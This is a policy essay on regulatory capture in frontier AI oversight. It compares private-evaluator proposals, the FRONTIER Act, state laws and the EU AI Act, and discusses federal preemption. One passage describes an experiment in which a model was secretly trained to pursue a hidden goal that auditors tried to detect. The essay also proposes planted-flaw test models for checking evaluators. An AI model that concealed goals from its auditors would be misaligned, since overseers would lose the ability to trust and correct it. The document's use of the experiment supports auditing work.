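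In the 2026 version of their proposal for regulatory markets, Hadfield and Clark try to make competition serve the public. They argue that governments don't know enough to write technical rules for AI, and that leaving those rules to industry bodies lets unelected people make political choices. Under their plan, the government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licensed private regulators would work out how to achieve it. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch later.

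These regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on safety, because a regulator whose clients missed the government's target could lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark also suggest limiting each regulator's market share, so that if the government closed a bad one, its clients could switch to another. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy these services.

The plan works best where officials can count failures. A government can compare the crash records of cars that different regulators oversee, and soon see which regulator is too lenient. It can't compare evaluators by the number of AI-assisted biological attacks their clients' models have caused if there have been none. For this risk, Hadfield and Clark propose an expert group to license companies that attack models to find dangerous behaviour. The experts would judge whether a company's tests justify "high confidence"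 that a model does not make biological attacks easier, and would also decide what counts as high confidence. An industry that wanted lenient evaluators could therefore lobby the experts.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, responds to the objection that companies could capture private regulators. A private regulator gains clients by being less burdensome, but loses all of them if the government withdraws its licence. Its income doesn't depend on legislators, so it can afford experts who would be harder for companies to mislead. Hadfield concludes that the risk of capture is "probably not higher and may well be lower" than with a public regulator, but acknowledges that the whole plan relies on the government's ability to regulate the regulators.

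Hadfield's closest example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that makes rules for American stockbrokers, subject to SEC approval, and punishes those who break them. The Authority has no competitors, so an unhappy broker can't switch to a more lenient regulator. The example shows that a private body can regulate an industry under government supervision, but it is little evidence of what happens when the industry can choose between several regulators.

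Hadfield also expects supervision to be easier because there would probably be fewer private regulators than regulated companies. This is plausible for banks or employers that use AI, but much less so for the handful of frontier developers. With seven developers and four evaluators, losing one client could cost an evaluator half its income.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary system. A government commission would license several private bodies. Each could certify developers that met its safety standards and would audit them once a year. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. They could still be sued if they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if a model caused harm while they were using it themselves.

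Ball expects some developers to look for the most lenient body, which could set off a "race to the bottom". If the commission found that a body had ignored violations, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose its protection. Careful developers would therefore have reason to avoid a body with careless clients. Ball would also consider requiring the bodies' employees to sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who had recently worked in the industry from the bodies' boards, and limiting the share of staff with an industry background.

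Shared punishment could have the opposite effect if enough developers joined the same body. Revoking its licence would then expose most of the American AI industry to lawsuits on the same day, so the commission would hesitate to revoke it. Developers might feel safer in a large lenient body than in a small strict one. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when they investigated KPMG for selling illegal tax shelters. Andersen's collapse had left only four large audit firms, and the prosecutors settled with KPMG rather than risk leaving three.

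California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, had much in common with Ball's plan, but it did not pass that year. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and developers. As introduced, the bill would have let a developer use a certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage. Such a defence encourages developers to take part, but it also gives them more reason to seek out whichever body grants certificates most easily.

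### Paying an evaluator to be careful

*Both eyes open* uses game theory to compare two ways for a government to pay private regulators. A bounty goes only to a regulator that catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any regulator it discovers has missed unsafe behaviour.

In the model, a careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a careless regulator never does. Companies can see how careful their regulator is, and many learn to behave safely only when theirs is careful. The table shows the regulator's profit in that case, if the bounty or payment is 1.2 units.

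| | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. When a careful regulator makes companies behave safely, it catches nobody and earns nothing, so it stops being careful and the companies become unsafe again. A vigilant payment avoids this because the careful regulator keeps its 1.2 units as long as it misses nothing. The payment only has to be larger than the extra cost of being careful.

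The result changes when companies gain so much from haste that they are unsafe whoever watches them. A careful regulator must then catch both of two competing companies to keep the payment, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. Its expected profit is

−1 + 1.2 × 0.36 ≈ −0.57,

so it does better by being careless. *Both eyes open* treats this partly as an advantage, because regulators stop slowing companies down in cases where speed may be worth the risk. A government regulator that never gave up would prevent more unsafe behaviour in the model but would also block more useful risks. For catastrophic risk the advantage is doubtful, since private regulators could give up just when competition between developers was fiercest. A payment above about 2.8 units would keep them careful, and the model supports larger payments when an accident would hurt many people outside the company.

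The model assumes that the government can sometimes discover what a regulator missed, which requires the government to have its own expert officials. It also assumes that the government makes the payments, but under most AI proposals the developer pays, and the evaluator's main reason to be careful is that it could lose its licence.

### The evaluators in the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would create two kinds of evaluator. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private evaluator licensed by the government, to judge whether their frameworks and safety practices were good enough.

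The yearly auditor would not need a licence, but would have to show competence and experience in employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The fee rule would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year.

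The developer would also control many of the auditor's working conditions. It would have to provide the records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needed, but for security reasons it could insist that the auditor read documents on its premises without taking notes. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

An IVO would have a stronger position. It would decide how often to report, but at least every six months, and would send each report to the Under Secretary for AI Security and the developer at the same time. The developer could not hold back a bad report or negotiate its wording first, unless the IVO shared a draft, which section 5 does not forbid. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to fix, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough.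 If the IVO later concluded that new evidence undermined a favourable finding, it would have to report again within seven days.

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, even though the industry would pay its fees. The bill leaves most of the details to the Under Secretary, who must write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose their funding sources. Those rules could limit how much of an IVO's income came from one client, or make developers change IVOs every few years, but they could also be very weak. The bill's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't cover IVOs, so this basic protection would also be left to the Under Secretary.

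The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that had submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or failed its legal duties. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it verified fell short, unless it had recommended adequate corrections. This rule resembles the vigilant payment, because the IVO keeps its business only if it misses nothing that the government later discovers. The exception may encourage excessive caution. An IVO that recommended 40 corrections would have a better defence after an accident than one that recommended only the four most important, even if the long list distracted the developer.

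### Checking the checkers

The bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment to reproduce or confirm an evaluator's findings. The bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to ever use this power, or require a different IVO to do the second assessment.

| | Gujarat's new system | Yearly auditor under FRONTIER | IVO under FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
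| Who chooses the evaluator? | Nobody, because the draw is random | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, under rules not yet written |
| Who repeats the work? | Engineers, for a random fifth of readings | Nobody has to | An IVO, if the Under Secretary orders it |
| What does an inaccurate evaluator lose? | Part of its pay, in the second year | Perhaps its reputation | Its licence, if officials find out |

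There is a case for letting officials choose what to recheck. In a later experiment in Gujarat, the same four economists helped the regulator inspect some factories about twice as often, with most of the extra visits assigned at random. Pollution barely fell, because officials had already been choosing to visit the factories they most suspected. But officials who choose freely can spare a favoured company or harass an unpopular one. An Under Secretary could make a fixed share of checks at random and add extra checks wherever something looked wrong.

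Lawsuits would add little pressure. The bill would protect a licensed IVO from almost every claim over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries that result from the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Someone who lost only property could not sue. An IVO that had followed its legal duties and the Under Secretary's rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

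Some protection is probably necessary. An evaluator with $30 million a year in revenue could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster or buy insurance against one, so careful firms might refuse the work. But the bill protects careless IVOs as fully as careful ones. Capping damages at, say, five years' fees would leave an IVO with something to lose and still let it buy insurance. Section 5 also forbids an IVO to lie in a report but sets no fine, whereas a developer that misled the Under Secretary in its response could owe $1 million a day. An IVO that lied could lose its licence and might face prosecution under the general law against false statements to federal officials.

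The Government Accountability Office's yearly reports on IVOs would give some protection against a slow decline in standards. The office would examine the number of licensed IVOs, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones from entering the market and what threatened their independence, and it would recommend changes to Congress. The bill does not require the office to repeat any tests, so it would have more trouble discovering that an IVO had been too lenient with a developer than that the developer provided 80 percent of the IVO's income.

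### What developers allow now

Some developers already let outsiders test their models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research, a research group, has tested OpenAI's models. In 2023 Anthropic hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to examine whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons. These tests were voluntary, so the evaluators saw only what the companies agreed to show them.

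An evaluator's access to a model can matter more than its formal independence. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers secretly trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. An evaluator that the developer does not pay may still miss a serious danger if it has only a customer's access.

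But a company that grants access can usually take it away. METR has said in the past that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on the companies for access to the models it studies. If a critical report made it harder to get access next time, METR would have a reason to soften the report. Ending an agreement just after a bad report would embarrass the developer, so the threat may be weak. Under FRONTIER, by contrast, a very large developer would have to give an IVO access by law and could pay up to $1 million for each day it failed to do so.

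Evaluators who work closely with a developer for years may also come to share its outlook, as some bank examiners did after working inside the banks they supervised. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its examiners had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim found that many had become too deferential to the banks, and one employee recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks. Cultural capture of this kind requires no bribe or job offer. AI evaluators may be especially open to it because many come from the companies they assess. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, as Hadfield and Clark note. People with that background also know where to look for problems, so a strict ban on hiring them would make evaluators more independent but less competent.

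### The licence as a target

The Cato Institute, writing about the longer draft that came before FRONTIER, warned that licensing evaluators "raises concerns about regulatory capture". As Stigler would have predicted, the first few IVOs could try to keep out new evaluators by asking the Under Secretary to require more experience or more expensive equipment, supposedly to ensure quality. Developers could lobby for licensing a friendly evaluator or against licensing one that had embarrassed them. The Under Secretary could set up expert panels to advise on licences, but the bill does not specify who should sit on them.

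Cato also saw an advantage in private evaluators, who could contradict a government that invented a safety problem to punish a company. During the dispute over Fable 5, officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no independent report that both had received before the dispute began. An IVO's regular assessments could have provided one. But an evaluator may not want to contradict an official who can revoke its licence. An IVO could appeal to the courts if it lost its licence for no good reason, though it might run out of money before it won.

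A system closer to Gujarat's would give developers and officials less to influence. Very large developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and a random draw could assign each an IVO for two or three years. Cost would not be a serious obstacle, because a developer in this group has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, and a $15 million yearly assessment would take less than half a percent of its AI spending. A developer could object to an IVO with a real conflict of interest, such as shares in a rival, but could not dismiss one for being strict.

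Random assignment has drawbacks that were minor in Gujarat. Any competent engineer can measure smoke, but an IVO that is excellent at testing for cyberattacks may know little about biology. An evaluator might also need months to understand a developer's systems, and each change of evaluator would give more people access to the developer's secrets. Separate draws for each type of risk would solve the problem of expertise. Longer terms would reduce the other two problems, but would also give evaluators more time to become friendly with the companies.

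Officials would still need a way to tell good evaluators from bad ones without waiting for a disaster. They could copy the hidden-goal experiment by giving every IVO a test model with a known flaw and recording which of them found it. This would let officials check evaluations against a known answer, which they otherwise can't do, though only for flaws they know how to create. They would have to keep secret which model was the test, since an IVO that knew could take extra care with it, as KPMG did with the audits on its list of inspections.

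## Which of these features appear in actual AI laws and bills?

Every major AI safety law and bill since 2024 requires some kind of disclosure. Few of them expire, and only one comes close to requiring approval before release. When a law requires a developer to hire a private evaluator, the developer always chooses which one.

### Nine texts compared

The table covers California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as amended, Illinois's SB 315, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models. Two other texts have unusual features. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which is mostly about telling consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot, has a repeal date. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require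 testing before release.

The answers follow these rules:

- an expiry date counts only if it ends a law's main duties or powers, so an emergency order that lapses does not count;
- a review counts if the law sets a date or an interval for it;
- a definition of harm is closed if it lists the kinds of harm covered, and open if an official could add others;
- pre-approval means that an official must clear a model, so registering a company does not count;
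- agency rules count only if they bind developers or their evaluators.

A question mark means the wording supports more than one answer. A dagger marks an answer or row that still needs checking against the official text.

| Text | Expiry | Scheduled review | Coverage threshold, and who can change it | Harm | Disclosure | Pre-approval | Outside evaluation, and who chooses | Agency rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
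| SB 1047† | None | Yearly, of thresholds | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs; state agency, up or down | Open | Public | No | Yearly audit; developer | Yes |
| SB 53 | None | Yearly, of definitions† | 10²⁶, with most duties above $500 million in revenue; legislature | Closed | Public | No | Not required | Very few† |
| RAISE Act, amended | None† | Yearly report† | As in California; legislature?† | Closed | Public | No? | Not required | Yes |
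| Illinois SB 315 | None† | Unclear† | As in California; unclear who† | Closed | Public | No? | Audit; developer† | Unclear† |
| June 2026 draft | 3 years, for most safety parts | Yearly, of definitions | 10²⁶ and $50 million in revenue, with most duties above $500 million; Congress | Closed | Public | No | Twice-yearly; developer, from licensed IVOs | Yes, for 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Yearly for framework rules, every 2 years for thresholds | 10²⁶, with added duties by revenue and spending; agency, upwards only | Closed | Public | No? | Yearly audit, plus an IVO for the largest; developer | Yes |
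| EU AI Act and code† | None? | Yes, at several intervals | 10²⁵; European Commission, up or down | Open | Mostly to regulators | No | Under the code only; developer | Yes |
| Utah AI Policy Act† | July 2027 | Yearly report | None | Not defined | To consumers | No | None | Some |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill† | 7 years | Yearly plan | 10²⁶; Energy Secretary, if Congress agrees | Open | To the government | Yes? | Federal testing; government | Yes |

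The answers for the two 2026 federal proposals are based on the texts from the U.S. House of Representatives. Comparisons by CSIS and the Future of Privacy Forum support many of the answers for the states and the EU.

Three of the question marks are about the registration duties in New York, Illinois and FRONTIER. Under FRONTIER, a large developer without a current filing may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. That would amount to pre-approval if officials could reject a filing because of a model's risks, but they would have no such power. It is unclear whether the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires pre-approval, because it requires federal testing but does not clearly say that a system must pass.

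### Common, rare and missing

Published safety plans are the most widely accepted feature. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including companies' voluntary commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul, and found that all called for a safety plan, risk assessment, measures to reduce risk, and publication. It also observed that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that matched existing industry practice became law.

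A critic could take this as evidence that large developers got the law they wanted. It is at least consistent with corrosive capture, since a law that requires only what developers already do is easy to obey. It is weaker evidence of entrenching capture, because these laws place most of their duties on large developers and so do little to keep start-ups out.

Closed definitions of harm are nearly as common in American laws. SB 1047 had a catch-all category for other grave harms of comparable severity, which its successors dropped. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is much broader and covers damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. That would give unions, civil rights groups and rival companies a reason to lobby the agency, as the EU's definition does.

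Scheduled reviews are common too, but the reviewer is often the body that runs the scheme. The European Commission must consider each year whether to change the EU AI Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must also evaluate its own AI Office by August 2028. It must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, but the Act stays in force whatever the reports conclude.

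The EU has something close to a sunset clause, but with the default reversed. The Commission's power to change the computing threshold lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. A deadlock therefore extends the power, whereas under the June draft a deadlock would have ended it. This guards against accidental expiry, but opponents of the power need enough votes to end it.

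Of the enacted laws in the table, only Utah's has a repeal date. Legislators first set it for May 2025, a year after the law took effect. In 2025 they moved it to July 2027, and in the same session narrowed the duty to tell consumers about chatbots. This is a small success for expiry dates, since legislators revisited and changed the law. But the law cost little to comply with and few people wanted it repealed, so its renewal is poor evidence of what would happen to a frontier law that cost developers millions.

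The texts differ most on who can change the coverage threshold. California and the June draft leave changes to legislators, and officials can only make recommendations. The EU lets the Commission move the threshold in either direction and designate smaller models that it considers risky. Only FRONTIER lets an agency raise the threshold but not lower it. That provision also refers to lettered subsections in a numbered list of definitions, a mistake a court would probably overlook.

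Pre-approval is rare, though the White House briefly considered something like it. According to CSIS, after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of an order that would allow such models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June lets companies volunteer models for government testing before release but does not require them to wait for permission.

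Some features supported by evidence from other fields are missing. Gujarat assigned its pollution auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, but none of these laws or bills does either for private evaluators. FRONTIER also has no waiting period before its officials can take jobs at AI companies. General federal ethics law restricts how former senior officials may lobby their old departments, but mostly does not stop them from working for the companies they oversaw.

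### What California dropped

SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than SB 53 does. A developer would have needed the ability to shut a covered model down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to verify their customers' identities. If a violation caused serious harm, the state could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. If that computing cost $500 million, the maximum penalty would have been $50 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

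Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing in part that it selected models by size and cost, when a small model used for a sensitive task could be more dangerous. He commissioned a report from outside experts, which came out in June 2025 and emphasised transparency and third-party testing. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the bill, then built much of SB 53 around transparency.

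SB 53 still uses computing power and revenue to determine which developers it covers, so it did not resolve the governor's objection. A laboratory that spent $300 million training a model before selling anything would have been fully covered by SB 1047, but has only the lighter duties under SB 53. The biggest change between the two bills was in how much each requires of the companies it covers.

California also dropped most of the regulatory powers proposed in SB 1047. That bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with a seat for the AI industry, and let a state agency reset the computing threshold and write rules for auditors. Under SB 53, the state's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Free-market critics should count that as an improvement, because companies have little to gain from capturing a department that only gives advice.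 Safety advocates lost the shutdown duty, the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, concluded that shutdown rules had lost support. A month later, FRONTIER revived the idea, but put an official in charge of shutting models down. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to build a way to shut a model down quickly, but it gives an official far more power over individual companies.

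### New York's exchange, and the fate of audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it. The amended law drops that ban and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of those amounts. It also defines large developers by their revenue, as California does, instead of by their spending on computing power.

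New York's amended law lightened developers' duties but in return created an office inside the state's financial regulator that can write rules and collect disclosure statements. In California, both the duties and the agency shrank. Because New York officials gained discretion, developers there have more reason to stay on good terms with the office, even though they have less to fear from the statute itself.

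Legislators drop outside evaluation more often than most other features. CSIS reports that an early version of the RAISE Act required it, but that the requirement met fierce opposition and was removed before the bill was signed. SB 53 had no audit requirement at first. Legislators added one in July 2025, then removed it before the final version. Both laws now require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but not to use them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Virginia considered licensing independent verification organizations but decided to study the idea instead.

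Illinois kept its audit requirement, which shows that such a requirement can pass a state legislature. Developers still choose their auditors, and the state does not license those auditors. Utah legislators are discussing the resulting conflict of interest. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wants to know how to keep auditors honest when companies select and pay them, without making the government bigger.

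Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, answered that legislators should first define what an audit would measure. He suggested relying on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Auditors do need something to measure against, and agreed standards would make lenient auditors easier to catch. But waiting for a standard could delay audits for years, and the committees that write such standards usually include many people from the industry.

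### From the June draft to the July bill

The June draft was a broad package that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes FRONTIER as a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft. Obernolte and Trahan strengthened some parts and weakened others in the seven weeks between the draft and the bill.

Incident reporting became faster but narrower. The draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, and the bill gives them 72 hours. The draft also counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident. Read literally, that would have included every successful jailbreak, so officials might have received thousands of trivial reports. The bill removes this category and adds harm from catastrophic risks and some cases of deception by a model.

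Outside evaluation changed in a similar way. The draft would have required every developer with revenue above $500 million to hire a licensed IVO to check twice a year whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. FRONTIER assigns the first check to an unlicensed auditor and keeps IVOs for the very largest developers. That lowers costs for the next tier down, but no outsider would have to judge whether those developers' safety plans were adequate.

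The draft also gave officials several catch-all powers over evaluators. The director of the federal AI center could demand "any additional plan elements as needed", and had to revoke a licence on any finding that an IVO could not do its job. FRONTIER drops these phrases, so an official who wanted to punish an unwelcome evaluator would have fewer excuses. It keeps some of that discretion by letting the Under Secretary write any other rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing scheme.

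The draft barred governments from regulating an activity using information that companies had given the center about it. It also required the center to refer problems found in audits to the Attorney General, so a company facing a penalty could have argued that the first rule overrode the second. FRONTIER drops the first rule, which favours enforcement.

FRONTIER also authorises no money for the Under Secretary and lets the office charge fees only to cover the cost of registration, whereas the draft authorised $100 million a year for the center. Congress could provide money separately. In June a House committee advanced another Obernolte bill, which would give the federal AI center legal status and funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But under FRONTIER the Under Secretary, not the center, would be the regulator. An office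 without money for its own experts would depend on the companies for knowledge, which is one of the main routes to capture.

The most surprising omission from FRONTIER is the draft's protection for whistleblowers. The draft would have prohibited AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully reported breaches of federal AI law. FRONTIER does require the Under Secretary to accept confidential reports of safety incidents from any member of the public, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who it discovered had made one.

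The sponsors may have left whistleblower protections out of FRONTIER for practical reasons. Obernolte had already backed a separate AI whistleblower bill in 2025, and adding employment rules would probably have sent FRONTIER to a third committee. But without these protections, the bill lacks a check that does not depend on companies' own reports, on evaluators they pay or on officials they can lobby. California and Illinois have laws that protect AI whistleblowers, but New York's amended RAISE Act does not, so an employee there would have to rely on more general laws.

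### What FRONTIER would leave to the states

The fight over preemption began before either proposal. In November 2025, a few months after the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December the President ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also provided for possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous.

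An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested each of these moves, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An agency can sometimes displace state law, but only if Congress has given it the authority, so AI companies that want broad preemption need a federal statute.

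FRONTIER's version is in section 9. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risk;
- audits and other outside checks related to catastrophic risk, including any certificate, registration or approval that a developer must obtain before release;
- reporting of safety incidents to a government.

States could still protect children, regulate most uses of AI, decide what AI their own governments buy, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. The July bill's preemption is permanent but much narrower than the three-year preemption in the June draft, which covered every state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. Keith reports that Fiefia was still criticising a three-year preemption in December ("Three years is a lifetime in AI"), but that time limit was in the June draft,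 not the July bill.

The word "new" might mean obligations that a state adds after the federal law takes effect, in which case SB 53 would stay in force. It might also mean any obligation beyond the federal ones, in which case much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would be preempted. Under the bill, states may not "adopt or enforce" such laws, which suggests that it covers existing ones. The sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's description of their summary. The draft was clearer because it barred states from continuing such laws in effect.

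Section 9 would also leave gaps where no government could act. Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, earned $600 million last year and spent $900 million on AI over three years. California requires it to publish a safety framework. FRONTIER would not, because the company's spending is below $1 billion, and Section 9 would stop California from enforcing its own rule.

The gap in incident reporting may be wider. Only frontier developers would have to report incidents to the federal government, but the bill would bar states from requiring reports of incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. If thieves stole a powerful biology model trained with 10²⁴ operations, its developer would not have to report the theft to the federal government, and a state could not pass a law requiring AI developers to report such thefts. A court might read the ban more narrowly because the heading above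 this part of the bill refers to "frontier AI".

Oddly, a state might be able to ban the release of a model even if it could not require the company to hand over its test results. Section 9 does not clearly forbid a rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, like the one New York dropped, because such a rule is not obviously about disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Developers would argue that the rule conflicted with the federal scheme, and they might win.

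States would keep a role in enforcing the federal duties, since a state attorney general who opted in could receive incident reports and sue a developer that broke the rules. This would help guard against a federal agency that has grown too close to the industry, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A U.S. Attorney General friendly to the industry could therefore take over a strong case and settle it cheaply.

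### One national rule, or a minimum?

At the panel that Keith covered, Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and override state laws only where they directly conflict with federal law, for example because a company could not obey both. States could then exceed the federal rules, whereas Section 9 would make the federal rules the maximum in its three areas.

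Fiefia wanted Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states to handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Section 9 makes a similar division. His own Utah bill, which he withdrew earlier in 2026 and plans to bring back, would nevertheless require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. FRONTIER would probably displace those requirements but not the bill's protection for employees.

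Schruers argued for a single standard. He said that conflicting state rules are expensive to follow and burden smaller businesses most, and that some of these businesses may leave a state rather than comply. Public choice theory supports part of this argument, since high fixed costs help incumbents. But the argument applies better to rules for AI products in general than to frontier laws, which mostly exempt small firms. He also gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages, which conflict with laws that limit the personal data companies may collect. FRONTIER would not resolve this conflict, because section 9 leaves age verification to the states.

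Capture could occur under either arrangement. A single federal office gives lobbyists one place to concentrate their effort, and if they succeed, no stricter state can make up for it. With 50 states, companies have to win many more fights, but one large state can write a bad rule that the whole industry ends up following. A federal minimum limits the danger of a captured federal office better than the danger of a bad state rule, while Section 9 does the opposite.

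### Could the preemption outlive the duties?

FRONTIER also has no clause tying its preemption of state law to the federal duties that are supposed to replace that law. Developers could argue, based on recent decisions about other disclosure laws, that the disclosure rules in section 4 violate the First Amendment. If a court agreed but left the preemption in section 9 in place, developers would be free of both the federal and the state disclosure rules.

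When a court finds one part of a statute unconstitutional, it usually removes that part and keeps the rest. In 2020, for example, the Supreme Court struck down one exception to a federal ban on robocalls and left the ban in place. The Court asks whether Congress would have wanted the rest of the law without the invalid part. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it concluded that Congress would not have, and struck down an entire law on sports betting.

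States would rely on that second case. They could argue that FRONTIER was a bargain, and that Congress would never have stopped states from requiring disclosure without requiring it federally. This is reasonable, but a judge might reply that Congress could have written the link into the bill and didn't. Preemption without federal duties isn't inherently unlawful either. Since 1978 a federal law has stopped states from regulating air fares, even though the federal government gave up most of its control over them.

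The missing link also affects who would sue. Suppose the federal disclosure rules cost a developer $10 million a year, and the state rules would cost $12 million if they came back. If the preemption would survive a successful lawsuit against the federal rules, winning saves the developer $10 million a year. If the preemption would fall with the federal rules, winning costs it an extra $2 million a year, so it has no financial reason to sue.

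A one-sentence clause could fix this by letting states enforce their own laws on any subject where a court has blocked the federal duties. It should apply only to that subject, or a minor court defeat over incident reports could revive every state audit law. The clause would also give a state that wants its old law back some reason to hope the federal one fails, but that seems a smaller danger because the state would still have to persuade a court.

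The duties could also lose force without a court case. An Under Secretary without staff could neglect to enforce them, and a future Congress could repeal section 4 but keep section 9. State attorneys general could partly make up for weak enforcement, but they could not enforce a duty that no longer existed.

### Where the texts stand

California's law is the only one of the three state laws on frontier models in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. Signing the code of practice is optional, and Meta declined. Developers that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

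The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. Six sponsors, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, which referred it to two committees the same day. There is no public sign of a vote since then, and Keith reported in early December that states were still acting without a comprehensive federal law.

FRONTIER and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will both lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them but would have to start over in committee. Democrats are set to control both chambers by then, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Since several House Democrats rejected the June draft over preemption, a new version of FRONTIER may well leave more to the states. President Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber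 voted to override a veto.

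## Why would lawmakers open to lobbying adopt rules that resist it?

Companies lobby the same legislators who would write safeguards against capture. If organized groups can shape an AI law, they can also shape its expiry dates, audit rules and limits on officials. On the strong version of this objection, legislators adopt a safeguard only when it suits some organized group. On the weak version, they sometimes defy such groups, usually after a scandal, but lobbyists will weaken the safeguard once the public loses interest.

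Stigler's own example, airline regulation, counts against the strong claim that legislators only ever serve lobbies. In 1978 Congress deregulated air travel although most airlines initially opposed it, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), give much of the credit to economists' arguments and to politicians who took them up. The strong claim would also rule out the critics' own remedy of leaving AI to general law, because legislators who only ever served lobbies would pass a statute if the largest companies wanted one.

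The weak form has better support. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed its 2002 accounting law by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. The law required outside auditors to check public companies' financial controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for small companies, Congress exempted them permanently in 2010, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. The legal scholar John Coffee calls the pattern a "regulatory sine curve", in which strict rules follow a crash and then weaken as investors stop paying attention. Some of the exemptions may have been sensible, since the checks cost small companies proportionately more.

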